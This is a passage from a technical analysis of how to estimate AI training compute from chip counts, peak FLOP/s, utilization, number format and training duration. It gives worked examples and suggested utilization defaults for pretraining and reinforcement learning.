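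Reflection AI's engineers avoided the slow links by splitting Beam's experts and attention layers only within single racks, where the GPUs have fast connections, but they still reached only 21 percent utilization. NVIDIA reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of chip, compared with about 470 for Beam. Part of this gap may come from the number format, as NVIDIA's software can train in formats with fewer bits than the BF16 that Reflection AI mainly used. NVIDIA's figure also comes from a benchmark, not a real training run like Beam's.

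A company may accept low utilization on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues trained small mixture-of-experts models and found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, quality kept improving as the share of inactive parameters rose to about 98.5 percent, the highest they tested. But sparser models used the hardware less efficiently. Models with more than 96 percent inactive parameters could not complete the planned FLOP in five days on a cluster of four servers. The best design for that cluster was therefore less sparse than the best design per FLOP, but it still did not have the highest MFU.

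Companies with large budgets may not have high utilization, because they want the best model for their GPU-hours, and a sparse model at 20 percent utilization can beat a dense one at 40 percent.

### Measured utilization and model size

If Epoch AI's 2022 claim is right, MFU should fall as models get larger. The table compares measurements from Narayanan's 2021 paper, now mainly of historical interest, with two from 2026. One of the 2026 measurements comes from *EvoSkillRec*, a study of recommendation models, which choose what to show a user.

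| Source | Model | Chips | How engineers divided the work | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | Dense, 1.7 billion parameters | 32 A100 | Data | 33% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | Dense, 18.4 billion | 256 A100 | Data, tensor | 32% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | Dense, 146 billion | 1,536 A100 | Data, tensor, pipeline | 36% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | Dense, 1 trillion | 3,072 A100 | Data, tensor, pipeline | 39% |
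| Reflection AI, 2026 | Mixture of experts, 501 billion (23.4 billion active) | 6,144 GB300 | Tensor and expert division inside racks, data parallelism across them | 21% |
| *EvoSkillRec*, 2026 | Recommendation model, 59 million FLOP per example | 6 A800 | Data | 1.4% |

The 2021 values are again three quarters of the published ones. Contrary to the claim, MFU rose from 33 to 39 percent while the models grew about 600-fold and the clusters about 100-fold. Larger models have larger matrices, which GPUs multiply more efficiently, and communication did not grow much relative to arithmetic. The team chose its layouts for speed and raised the batch size along with the model, so the experiment shows only that size need not lower utilization. Speed per GPU stayed between 135 and 142 TFLOP/s until the models passed 76 billion parameters, and rose only after that.

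The lowest value belongs to a very small recommendation model. Such models mostly look up stored information about users and items, which uses memory heavily but involves little arithmetic. *EvoSkillRec* describes such low values as common for this kind of model. Epoch AI's 40 percent default for networks other than large language models would overestimate this run's compute by a factor of 28.

NVIDIA's benchmarks, like Narayanan's, show higher throughput per GPU for larger models. On GB300 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU, while Qwen3-235B, which has about a third as many parameters, ran at 974. *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 TFLOP/s per H100, or 56 percent of peak, the highest recent figure for a full training run in any of these sources. Much of the improvement since 2021 probably comes from better software.

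The claim is still partly true, because a large model has to be split across several chips, which adds communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* still says in 2026 that MFU falls with scale, and puts communication overhead at 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs and idle time at 15 to 25 percent in a four-stage pipeline. By Narayanan's formula, that much idle time implies only 12 to 20 microbatches, and a team with a larger batch would have less idle time. Beam has the lowest MFU of the language models in the table, but its sparse design explains that better than its size does.

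### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to tasks, software or another model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Generating these responses, called rollouts, takes far more chip-time than the training steps. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 32 H800 GPUs, generation took about 70 percent of each cycle, scoring 5 to 13 percent, and training 21 to 23 percent. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts generation at 70 to 80 percent of the time, and *BatchGen* (2026) at 60 to 80 percent.

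Generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity because a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for each one. Processing many responses together lets them share each read, but responses vary widely in length. As the short ones finish, fewer responses share each read and the chip's throughput drops.

Many systems also make every GPU wait for the last response before training begins. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured the waste on groups of four to eight GPUs. In one test, where the model wrote database queries on eight H200s, 99 percent of responses were complete after 36 seconds, but the last one took 157 seconds. Across all tests, idle GPUs and inefficient generation wasted 17 to 40 percent of GPU-hours. *TIDE* concludes that these systems reached 57 to 83 percent of the best achievable throughput.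 Their MFU is lower, because the best achievable throughput is well below peak.

Larger experiments lost even more GPU time. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that in a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, GPUs spent an average of about 50 percent of their time waiting for the slowest worker. In the traces behind *BatchGen*, the last few long responses took 30 to 80 percent of generation time, while each GPU had an average of half a response to work on.

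Developers can avoid the wait by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, with training using responses from a slightly older version of the model, but the training GPUs can then run out of responses. *ReFlow* (2026) tested such a system with 32 and 64 GPUs and found that the generating GPUs were idle for only 3.5 to 8.4 percent of each step, while the training GPUs were idle for 46.5 to 55.8 percent. ReFlow's method, which reuses earlier responses for training, cut the training GPUs' idle time to about 16 percent.

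None of these sources gives an MFU for a whole reinforcement-learning run, but Beam's published figures allow a rough estimate. Reflection AI used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation, so about 18 percent of the GPUs did the training. If those GPUs had an MFU similar to midtraining's 8 to 14 percent, they contributed 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points to the whole cluster's utilization.

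The best evidence for the generating GPUs' utilization is Reflection AI's test of how fast Beam answers users. In BF16, each GPU produced 211 tokens per second for requests with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, at a speed of 50 tokens per second for each user. Counting input, each GPU processed about 1,900 tokens per second. Generation needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × 23.4e9 FLOP per token, so each GPU performed about 8.9e13 FLOP/s, or about 4 percent of its peak. Utilization during reinforcement learning could be higher, because no user is waiting and the system can process more responses at once. It could also be lower, because the system stored and reused most of its input and so had less new text to process.

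With these assumptions, utilization across the whole cluster is about 5 percent. The same reasoning gives about 10 percent for a system like the one in *RollPacker*, if MFU is 35 percent in the training phase and 4 percent in generation. Both are well below the 20 percent Dean assumed for post-training when forecasting a leading company's compute.

The difference matters because reinforcement learning can use more chip-time than pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, more than twice the GPU-days of its pretraining. If all those GPUs ran throughout, the 30 percent default gives 1.7e25 FLOP, which exceeds the European Union's 1e25 threshold even without pretraining. A 5 percent assumption gives 2.9e24, or about 6e24 with pretraining, which is below the threshold.

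These totals count text generation as part of training. An estimate of the FLOP for the training steps alone would use only the training GPUs, and for Beam it would be less than half as large.

### What to assume for each type of run

The values below are judgments based on these measurements. They are meant for an estimator who knows the chip count, the chip model and the full duration but has no reported utilization, and they are relative to the chip's peak in a 16-bit format.

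| Type of run | Utilization to assume | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Dense language model, pretraining by an experienced team | 30% | 20–50% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, pretraining | 20% | 10–40% |
| Language model of unknown design, pretraining | 25% | 10–50% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, training on very long texts | 10% | 5–20% |
| Reinforcement learning, counting generated text | 5–10% | 2–20% |
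| Language model trained by a team that did little tuning | 10% | 5–30% |
| Recommendation model | 2% | 0.5–10% |

The value for dense models starts from the 32 to 39 percent that Narayanan's team achieved and allows for restarts and interruptions, which took up about a quarter of Beam's time. The value for mixture-of-experts models is slightly above Beam's 14 percent for the whole run, because Beam's engineers fixed several problems late in the run and because NVIDIA's benchmarks were much faster. The range is wide because a single production run is limited evidence.

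Estimators should calculate compute separately for each stage of a model's training. Utilization can differ by a factor of three or more between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so using a single average requires guessing how the developer divided its chip-time between them.

Published details about the layout or batch size are worth using, but they will not remove the uncertainty. Sarkar and colleagues built a model that predicts MFU from the architecture, parallelism strategy and hardware. Even after they calibrated it on their own cluster, its predictions differed from the measured values by up to 15 percent on average, and an outsider has far less information than they had.

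## How hardware generation and number format change the right default

The utilization values suggested above are fractions of a chip's peak speed in a 16-bit format. Using them with any other peak gives a wrong estimate, because H and U affect the estimate only through their product, the speed each chip actually achieved.

*Deep Ignorance* reports 558 TFLOP/s per H100. That is 56 percent of the chip's peak in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 70 percent of the speed the chip can reach in practice on matrix multiplication. It is also 28 percent of the chip's peak in the 8-bit format FP8 and 14 percent of 3,958 TFLOP/s, the highest speed on NVIDIA's product page. Someone who multiplied the 56 percent by 3,958 TFLOP/s would overestimate the compute fourfold.

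### Peak performance and memory bandwidth by generation

The peaks below are in TFLOP/s and apply to dense matrices, for which the chip does every multiplication. The last column is memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) divided by the 16-bit peak.

| Chip | FP32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per 1,000 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 10.6 | 21.2 | – | 0.73 TB/s | 35 |
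| V100 | 15.7 | 125 | – | 0.90 TB/s | 7.2 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 19.5 | 312 | – | 2.04 TB/s | 6.5 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 TB/s | 3.4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8.0 TB/s | 3.6 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 22 TB/s | 5.5 |
| TPU v5p | – | 459 | 459 | 2.77 TB/s | 6.0 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | – | 918 | 918 | 1.64 TB/s | 1.8 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | 7.38 TB/s | 3.2 |

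The figures for older GPUs come from NVIDIA's P100 datasheet, *Tesla Volta V100 datasheet* (2019) and *A100 datasheet*, and the H100 figures come from NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA lists the B200's peaks and bandwidth as totals for eight GPUs, so the table gives one-eighth of each total. The figures for all three TPUs come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. A P100 could read 35 bytes in the time it took to do 1,000 FLOP, and an H100 can read about a tenth as many. Most of the drop came with the V100, when NVIDIA added tensor cores, which are circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. Peak 16-bit speed rose nearly sixfold, while memory bandwidth rose by 23 percent. The decline has since stopped on NVIDIA's chips, as the B200 has about the same ratio as the H100.

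A low ratio limits utilization for any operation that does little arithmetic on the data it reads:

highest possible utilization = FLOP done per byte read × bytes the chip can read per FLOP

Memory bandwidth allows an operation that does 100 FLOP per byte to run at full speed on a P100, but limits it to 72 percent of peak on a V100, 34 percent on an H100 and 18 percent on a Trillium TPU. Multiplying large matrices needs far fewer bytes per FLOP, so memory mostly slows the other parts of training.

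Generating text is different because its main bottleneck is memory access, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). In a 16-bit format, each active parameter takes up 2 bytes and needs about 2 FLOP per token, so a single response uses about 1 FLOP per byte read from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a P100 would have to work on about 29 responses at once, and an H100 on about 295. Reinforcement learning involves generating text, so a utilization default from older GPUs is especially unreliable for reinforcement learning on newer ones.

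Pretraining utilization has not fallen in the same way. Narayanan's team achieved utilization on A100s at least as high as Patterson and colleagues did on P100s, even though P100s have more than five times the bytes per FLOP. *Deep Ignorance* reports even higher utilization on H100s. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of memory because the model and software change along with the chip, but they don't support lowering the pretraining default just because a chip is newer.

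### DeepSeek-V3 and FP8 training

Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. The H100 and B200 have twice the peak throughput in FP8 as in BF16, so a run's calculated utilization halves when an estimator switches from the BF16 peak to the FP8 peak.

DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model partly in FP8. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claims to be the first to validate its FP8 framework on an extremely large model. Most of the matrix multiplication ran in FP8, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), but DeepSeek kept more precise formats for operations sensitive to rounding, including attention, normalization and routing tokens to experts.

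DeepSeek used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at about 250 billion FLOP per token, which gives a real speed of

(1e12 × 250e9) / (180,000 × 3,600) = 386 TFLOP/s per GPU

If the H800 has the same peaks as the H100, this throughput is 39 percent of the BF16 peak and 19.5 percent of the FP8 peak. The BF16 figure falls to 35 percent if we leave out attention and count only 6 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters.

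DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 3.7e24 FLOP. The 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining give quite different totals at a default utilization of 30 percent, depending on the peak:

| Peak | TFLOP/s | Estimate at 30% | Estimate / operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 | 2.8e24 FLOP | 0.77 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 5.7e24 FLOP | 1.5 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.1e25 FLOP | 3.1 |

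The last row would put DeepSeek-V3 above the European Union's 1e25 threshold, although the operation count is well below it.

Neither dense peak describes DeepSeek's mixture of formats exactly. If a share f of the FLOP runs in FP8 and the rest in BF16, and FP8 is twice as fast, the peak for the mixture is

P_mixed = P_BF16 / (1 − f/2)

With f at 80 percent, this is about 1,650 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek's utilization is 23 percent. Outsiders who don't know f can't use this formula. Engineers avoid the problem by dividing by the BF16 peak regardless of the format used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, does this for both GPUs and TPUs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does it even for training in a 4-bit format, and explains that the resulting MFU measures effective throughput rather than how busy the 4-bit circuits are. If a developer publishes an MFU without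 naming the peak, BF16 is therefore the best guess.

Under this convention, an FP8 run should have a higher utilization than a similar BF16 run, but less than twice as high, because FP8 speeds up only matrix multiplication. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of execution time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. If a BF16 run divided its time the same way and FP8 halved the matrix multiplication time, training would run about 1.5 times as fast for Llama and at most 1.3 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3. An outsider who knows that a developer used FP8 can keep the BF16 peak and raise the default utilization by a third to a half, from 30 percent to between 40 and 45. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same reasoning raises the default from 20 percent to about 27. DeepSeek reached a higher utilization, 35 to 39 percent, perhaps because its engineers had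 designed the model around the hardware.

The choice of peak will matter more as chips gain shorter number formats. NVIDIA's B300, a later Blackwell chip, has a dense FP4 peak of 13,500 TFLOP/s, six times its BF16 peak. For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA's preliminary figures are 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, 17,500 in FP8 and 35,000 in its own 4-bit training format. A Rubin GPU running at 1,500 TFLOP/s would have a utilization of 38, 9 or 4 percent, depending on which of these peaks is used.

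The number format changes a chip's peak FLOP/s but not the total training compute being estimated. Epoch AI and estimates under EU law count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so an estimator should not reduce the FLOP count of a low-precision run.

### Sparsity peaks and unreachable peaks

From the A100 onward, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can skip multiplications by zero when half the entries of a matrix have been set to zero in a regular pattern. For such matrices, NVIDIA lists an "effective" speed of twice the dense peak, which counts the skipped multiplications. Ordinary pretraining uses dense matrices, and according to the Epoch AI guide, sparsity matters only for inference, when a trained model is in use. Using the sparsity peak in the formula therefore doubles the estimate.

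It is easy to use a sparsity peak by mistake, because NVIDIA presents the figures differently from one chip to the next. The A100 datasheet lists the peaks with and without sparsity side by side. On the H100 product page, the 16-bit and 8-bit tensor-core figures are sparsity peaks, marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an early H100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), they are half as high without sparsity. The B200 specifications give both figures for FP4 but only the sparsity figure for FP8 and BF16.

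Halving the peak with sparsity gives the peak without it for FP8 and BF16, but not always for FP4. Eight B300s have an FP4 peak of 144 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s) with sparsity and 108 without it. For Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 50 PFLOP/s with sparsity for inference and 35 without it for training.

Some chips also cannot reach their advertised dense peak. *LLMQ* (2025), a project that trains language models on consumer GPUs, timed one very large matrix multiplication on several chips. NVIDIA's L40S reached about 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s, and the DGX Spark, a desktop machine, reached about 70 percent of its peak. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5060 Ti, reached about 103 and 108 percent of theirs. A default that suits the H100, where the practical maximum is 80 percent of peak, could be somewhat too high for an L40S and too low for a gaming card.

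### When the number format is unknown

Epoch AI's guide suggests guessing an unreported number format from the date and the developer. Researchers rarely used FP16 before 2019, so the default for earlier work is FP32. Since mid-2020, the training software PyTorch has switched to 16-bit numbers automatically on hardware that supports them. For a big model from a company, the guide assumes the fastest format, FP16 or BF16, because the company has engineers to set it up and would save a lot of money. For other models, it assumes the training software's default settings.

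The 2022 guide does not cover FP8 training. An estimator who still followed the rule of picking the fastest format for corporate models would use FP8 on an H100 and a 4-bit format on Rubin, and a 30 percent default would be far too high for those peaks. The BF16 peak is the safer choice for a recent model whose training format is unknown. If the developer trained in FP8, the BF16-based estimate is probably a quarter to a third too low, based on the speed-ups above. Wrongly assuming the FP8 peak doubles the estimate.

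MedBERT, a small medical language model, shows how wide the range can be for older work. Its developers trained it for one week on one V100 but did not say which format they used or whether the training used the tensor cores. Epoch AI says that these two unknowns could change the compute by a factor of 4. It doesn't give the calculation, but the datasheet peak of 125 TFLOP/s is about four times what the V100's ordinary cores could do in FP16, if they run FP16 at twice their FP32 speed, as the P100's do. At 30 percent utilization the week of training then comes to:

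| Assumption | Peak | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on tensor cores | 125 TFLOP/s | 2.3e19 FLOP |
| FP16 on ordinary cores | 31 TFLOP/s | 5.7e18 FLOP |
| FP32 | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 2.8e18 FLOP |

If training might have used FP32, the range is eightfold. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the table assumes 30 percent utilization throughout, while a program that uses the tensor cores badly reaches a lower share of their peak. Using the geometric mean of the range, about 8e18 FLOP, keeps the estimate within a factor of 3 of both ends.

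Tensor cores reach full speed only under certain conditions, such as matrix dimensions that are multiples of 8, which is why Epoch AI was cautious about Image GPT. For models unlikely to meet these conditions, Epoch AI's guide recommends using the ordinary FP16 peak or reducing the utilization. The A100 has the same fourfold gap, with FP16 peaks of 78 TFLOP/s on ordinary cores and 312 on tensor cores. Today's large language models spend most of their FLOP on big matrix multiplications, which suit tensor cores, so uncertainty about meeting the conditions mainly affects small or older models.

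Even when a paper states its number format, identifying it can introduce errors. Epoch AI now classifies the formats in its database with a language model, which had an error rate of 4 percent in a test on 192 AI models.

### When the chip is unknown

Some papers don't name the GPU at all. The first resort is context, such as the fact that Google tends to use its own TPUs. Where context gives nothing, Epoch AI recommends an average peak for the year of publication, which it calculated from the hardware in 35 papers:

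| Year | Average FP32 peak (TFLOP/s) | Average FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 1.58 | – |
| 2014 | 3.35 | – |
| 2015 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
| 2016 | 6.83 | – |
| 2017 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 67.9 | 420 |
| 2020 | 58.1 | 420 |
| 2021 | 64.7 | 366 |

The averages in the later rows can mislead. The average FP16 peak for 2019 is 420 TFLOP/s, but a V100 has 125, Google's TPU v3 has about 123 per chip, and even the A100, released in 2020, has 312. Some of the entries are probably boards or servers with several chips. Multiplying 420 by a count of single V100s would overestimate their combined peak more than threefold. The averages also cover so few papers that they can fall from one year to the next even as chips get faster, as happened in 2021.

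The table ends in 2021, so for recent models an estimator has to guess the generation. A guess that is off by one generation changes the assumed 16-bit peak by a factor of 3.2 between the A100 and H100, 2.3 between the H100 and B200, and 2 to 2.5 between successive TPUs from the v5p to Ironwood. If the A100 and H100 are equally plausible, their geometric mean of 555 TFLOP/s is within a factor of 1.8 of both. Choosing the wrong version of the right chip causes a much smaller error. The V100 that fits an ordinary server slot peaks at 112 TFLOP/s, compared with 125 for the faster version, which Epoch AI suggests assuming for any model trained on a server cluster.

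Counting chips in "H100 equivalents" can reintroduce the number format problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers have, converts every chip by its 8-bit peak, with the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s. Anyone who turns such a total into training compute with a 16-bit utilization default has to multiply by the H100's 16-bit peak, 989 TFLOP/s, instead. This works for Blackwell chips and Ironwood, which like the H100 are twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit, but not for every chip. A TPU v5p counts as 0.23 H100s by its 8-bit peak and 0.46 by its 16-bit peak, while a Rubin GPU would count as 8.8 and 4.0.

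### Whether 30 to 40 percent suits each generation

All the percentages below are fractions of the 16-bit dense peak in steady running, apart from the fleet average and possibly DeepSeek-V3.

| Chip | Measured utilization | Does 30–40% fit? |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 25–35% for two small models, 30–75% for most image classifiers | Yes |
| V100 | 20% for GPT-3 | Probably too high for very large models |
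| A100 | 32–39% for Narayanan's language models | Yes |
| H100 and H800 | 56% for *Deep Ignorance*, 39% for DeepSeek-V3, 25% on average across a fleet | Yes, with a wide margin |
| Blackwell | 21% for Beam, 55% for DeepSeek-V3 in an NVIDIA benchmark | Too few runs to tell |
| TPU v2 and v3 | 52–63% for two small models, 39% for GShard | Yes, or slightly low |
| TPU v5p to Ironwood, Rubin | No measurement to go by | Unknown |

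The evidence is best for the A100 and H100. For a dense language model on either chip, 30 percent is still a better choice than 40 because a run's full duration includes interruptions. For the P100, whether the 30 to 40 percent range applies depends on the number format. Patterson and colleagues' two models ran at 4.7 and 6.7 TFLOP/s, which would be 44 and 63 percent of the P100's FP32 peak. An FP32 run from before 2019 may therefore have had higher utilization than the default.

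The V100 figure comes from a single, early model at that scale, but it agrees with Epoch AI's caution about tensor cores. For a large language model on V100s, 20 to 30 percent seems more sensible than 40.

On Blackwell, the two figures differ by more than a factor of 2, and only Beam's comes from a real training run. Replacing the peak that Reflection AI used with the 2,500 TFLOP/s that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calculates for the GB200 would lower Beam's 21 percent to 19. If the NVIDIA benchmark used FP8, its speed is 27 percent of the FP8 peak. Both results are for mixture-of-experts models, so neither shows what a dense model would reach on these chips. Until more developers publish figures, the type of model is a better guide to utilization than whether the chips are Blackwell.

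For recent TPUs, peak performance figures are public but training measurements are scarce. Results from the v2 and v3 can't safely be applied to them, because Trillium has less than a third of the v5p's bytes per FLOP and Ironwood added a faster FP8 mode. The measurement method also needs checking. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model's FLOP by the time the chips spent executing the operations that contain them. This excludes waiting time, so the resulting MFU would be higher than one measured over elapsed time, and using it in the formula would overestimate training compute.

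## Uncertainty in chip count and training duration

Outsiders often have to estimate chip-time as well as utilization. For many commercial models, the number of chips and the length of the run come from news reports, satellite images or second-hand accounts. An estimator can do without these two figures only when the developer publishes GPU-hours, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3.

### Which chips to count

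A chip count in a news story may refer to the chips a company has announced, installed, or allocated to one training run, or to those working at a given moment. The correct input to the formula is the number allocated to the run, as long as the utilization figure accounts for chips that were not working.

Announced chips can take months to arrive. Vladimir Nesov writes in a LessWrong comment that part of a new system is usually online several months to a year before the bulk of it, and that the first news about cloud access appears at that point. A news story about a new cluster may therefore describe only a fraction of its final chip count.

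A data center can have far more chips than any one training run uses, and Erben and colleagues note that a run may not use the whole cluster. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. An outsider who assumed that a single run used every chip at the site for that long would estimate about 1.5e27 FLOP, whatever the run's actual size.

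Company-wide totals are an even worse guide to the size of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, across research, training and serving users. The cluster that trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 probably had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or roughly a sixth of the 2024 total. More chips also do not always mean a bigger run. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

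Sometimes the only clue is a site's power capacity. Epoch AI links power to chips with the formula

power = number of chips × TDP × 1.82 × PUE

TDP is the chip's rated power, 700 watts for an H100. The factor of 1.82 covers the other equipment in the servers. PUE is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, and it averaged 1.14 in specialized AI data centres in 2023. A 100-megawatt site would therefore hold about 69,000 H100s. If the 100 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, PUE drops out and the count is about 78,000. Both figures are for installed chips, so the estimator still has to guess how many the run used.

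The gap between allocated and working chips is usually small. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that K2, an open language model with 65 billion parameters, was trained on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with four more servers in reserve to replace broken ones. Counting the reserve would give 512 GPUs instead of 480, or 7 percent too many. Large clusters need proportionally fewer spares. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (Erben and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2024) calculates that 480 spare servers would be enough for a million GPUs, less than half a percent of the cluster.

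Some newer systems let the number of working chips vary during training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides a cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, so 5 to 10 percent of the GPUs drop out while the others keep training. For such runs, the useful figure is the average number of participating chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept this average from developers, because logs for every GPU would be unwieldy.

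### Clusters that grow during a run

If a developer adds chips during training, the estimator should split the run into periods with a constant number of chips and add up their chip-time:

C = (N₁ × L₁ + N₂ × L₂ + …) × H × U

Suppose a run uses 40,000 GPUs for 30 days, 70,000 for the next 30 and 100,000 for the last 60. The total is 9.3 million GPU-days, an average of 77,500 GPUs over 120 days. Using the final count for the whole run would give 12 million GPU-days, 29 percent too high, and using the opening count would give about half the true figure. If the new chips are from a different generation, each period also needs its own peak performance and utilization.

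Outsiders seldom know exactly when a training cluster was expanded. If they know only that it grew steadily, they can average the starting and final chip counts. If a cluster doubles in size at a steady rate during a run, using the final count overstates the chip-time by a third. Using a published maximum can also overstate it. Reflection AI used "up to" 8,576 GPUs to generate text for Beam's reinforcement learning, so multiplying that number by the full four weeks gives an upper limit on the chip-time.

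### Start and end dates

When a developer has not published the training duration, an estimator can limit it by finding the earliest possible start and the latest possible end. Training can't start before the chips are in place, so news of a cluster opening or satellite images of finished buildings can give an earliest start. It has to end before the model's release. But these limits can be far apart, because a model may be released months after training ends. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's training likely began in May 2024 and ended in September, about five months before its release in February 2025. If those dates are right, counting from mid-May to the release would give more than twice the actual duration.

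Even when the start and end months of a training run are correct, its duration is still somewhat uncertain. A run from May to September could last from 93 days (31 May to 1 September) to 152 days (1 May to 30 September).

Without training dates, the estimator has to assume a typical duration. Erben and colleagues say that training a state-of-the-art model usually takes two to four months, but elsewhere in the same study they give two to six months. The geometric mean of the shorter range is 2.8 months, which is within a factor of 1.4 of either end. The geometric mean of the longer range is 3.5 months, which is within a factor of 1.7 of either end.

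Smaller teams can take much longer to train a model. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates a training time of about 215 days for the 40-billion-parameter version of Salamandra, a family of open language models from Spain. That version was still in training at the time. The training durations below come from sources of varying quality.

| Model | Chips | Length of pretraining | Source of the length |
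|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 22 days | Developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 54 days | Published GPU-hours divided by chips |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 66–74 days | Calculated from utilization |
| GPT-4 | About 25,000 A100 | 90–100 days | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100 | 90–165 days | Outside estimate |
| Salamandra 40B | Not given here | About 215 days | Developer's forecast |

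The Llama entry needs a calculation because a widely quoted figure, 54 days, covers only part of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes these 54 days as a snapshot period in which Meta counted interruptions, but Erben and Erdil describe the whole run as lasting 54 days. Reaching 3.8e25 FLOP in that time would require 50 percent utilization, and they put Llama's MFU at 41 percent. At 41 percent, 16,384 H100s would need 66 days, or 74 if they spent only 90 percent of the time training. The error doesn't affect Erben and Erdil's failure rate, since Meta counted the failures over the same 54 days, but using 54 days in a hardware-based estimate would make the result 18 to 27 percent too low.

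### Downtime and double counting

*MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pretraining will take, divides a run's elapsed time into effective training, the initial start-up, recovery from faults and saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model that allow training to resume after a failure. Developers often publish the share of elapsed time that went to effective training. If that share is E, there are two equivalent ways to calculate training compute:

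C = N × elapsed time × H × (steady MFU × E)

C = N × effective training time × H × steady MFU

The estimate will be wrong if the utilization figure and the training duration cover different periods. Applying Beam's steady MFU to all 21.9 days, as in the earlier example, ignores the lost time and makes the estimate too high. Multiplying the roughly 17 days of useful training by the whole-run utilization of 14 percent subtracts the lost time twice and makes the estimate 23 percent too low.

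Estimators should subtract downtime only once. They should use a utilization averaged over the whole run if the duration is in calendar days, and one measured during steady running if it is in days of effective training. Similarly, a utilization averaged over all allocated chips already accounts for broken ones, so estimators should not also remove those from the chip count.

The defaults suggested earlier, such as 30 percent for a dense language model, already allow for interruptions, so they should be applied to calendar days. Salamandra's developers instead published "effective" pretraining times of 36 and 49 days for their two smaller models and said that the real times were slightly longer. Effective durations like these call for a slightly higher default. If the team spent about 90 percent of the elapsed time training, the 30 percent default becomes 33 percent.

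If a source doesn't explain what its duration includes, the extra uncertainty is small for a well-run cluster and larger for one like Beam's.

### Failures on large clusters

The estimate mentioned earlier, that failures cost Llama 3 only about 1 point of MFU, comes from Erben and Erdil. Their formula for the share of time lost is

L = c/t + g × λ × t/2

Here c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t is the time between checkpoints, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of one GPU. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the cluster repeats after failures, which averages half a checkpoint interval per failure. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ).

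For Llama 3, Erben and Erdil used 2.4 seconds per checkpoint and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about one every three hours for 16,384 GPUs. With these values, the best interval between checkpoints is about 4 minutes, and 2.1 percent of training time is lost.

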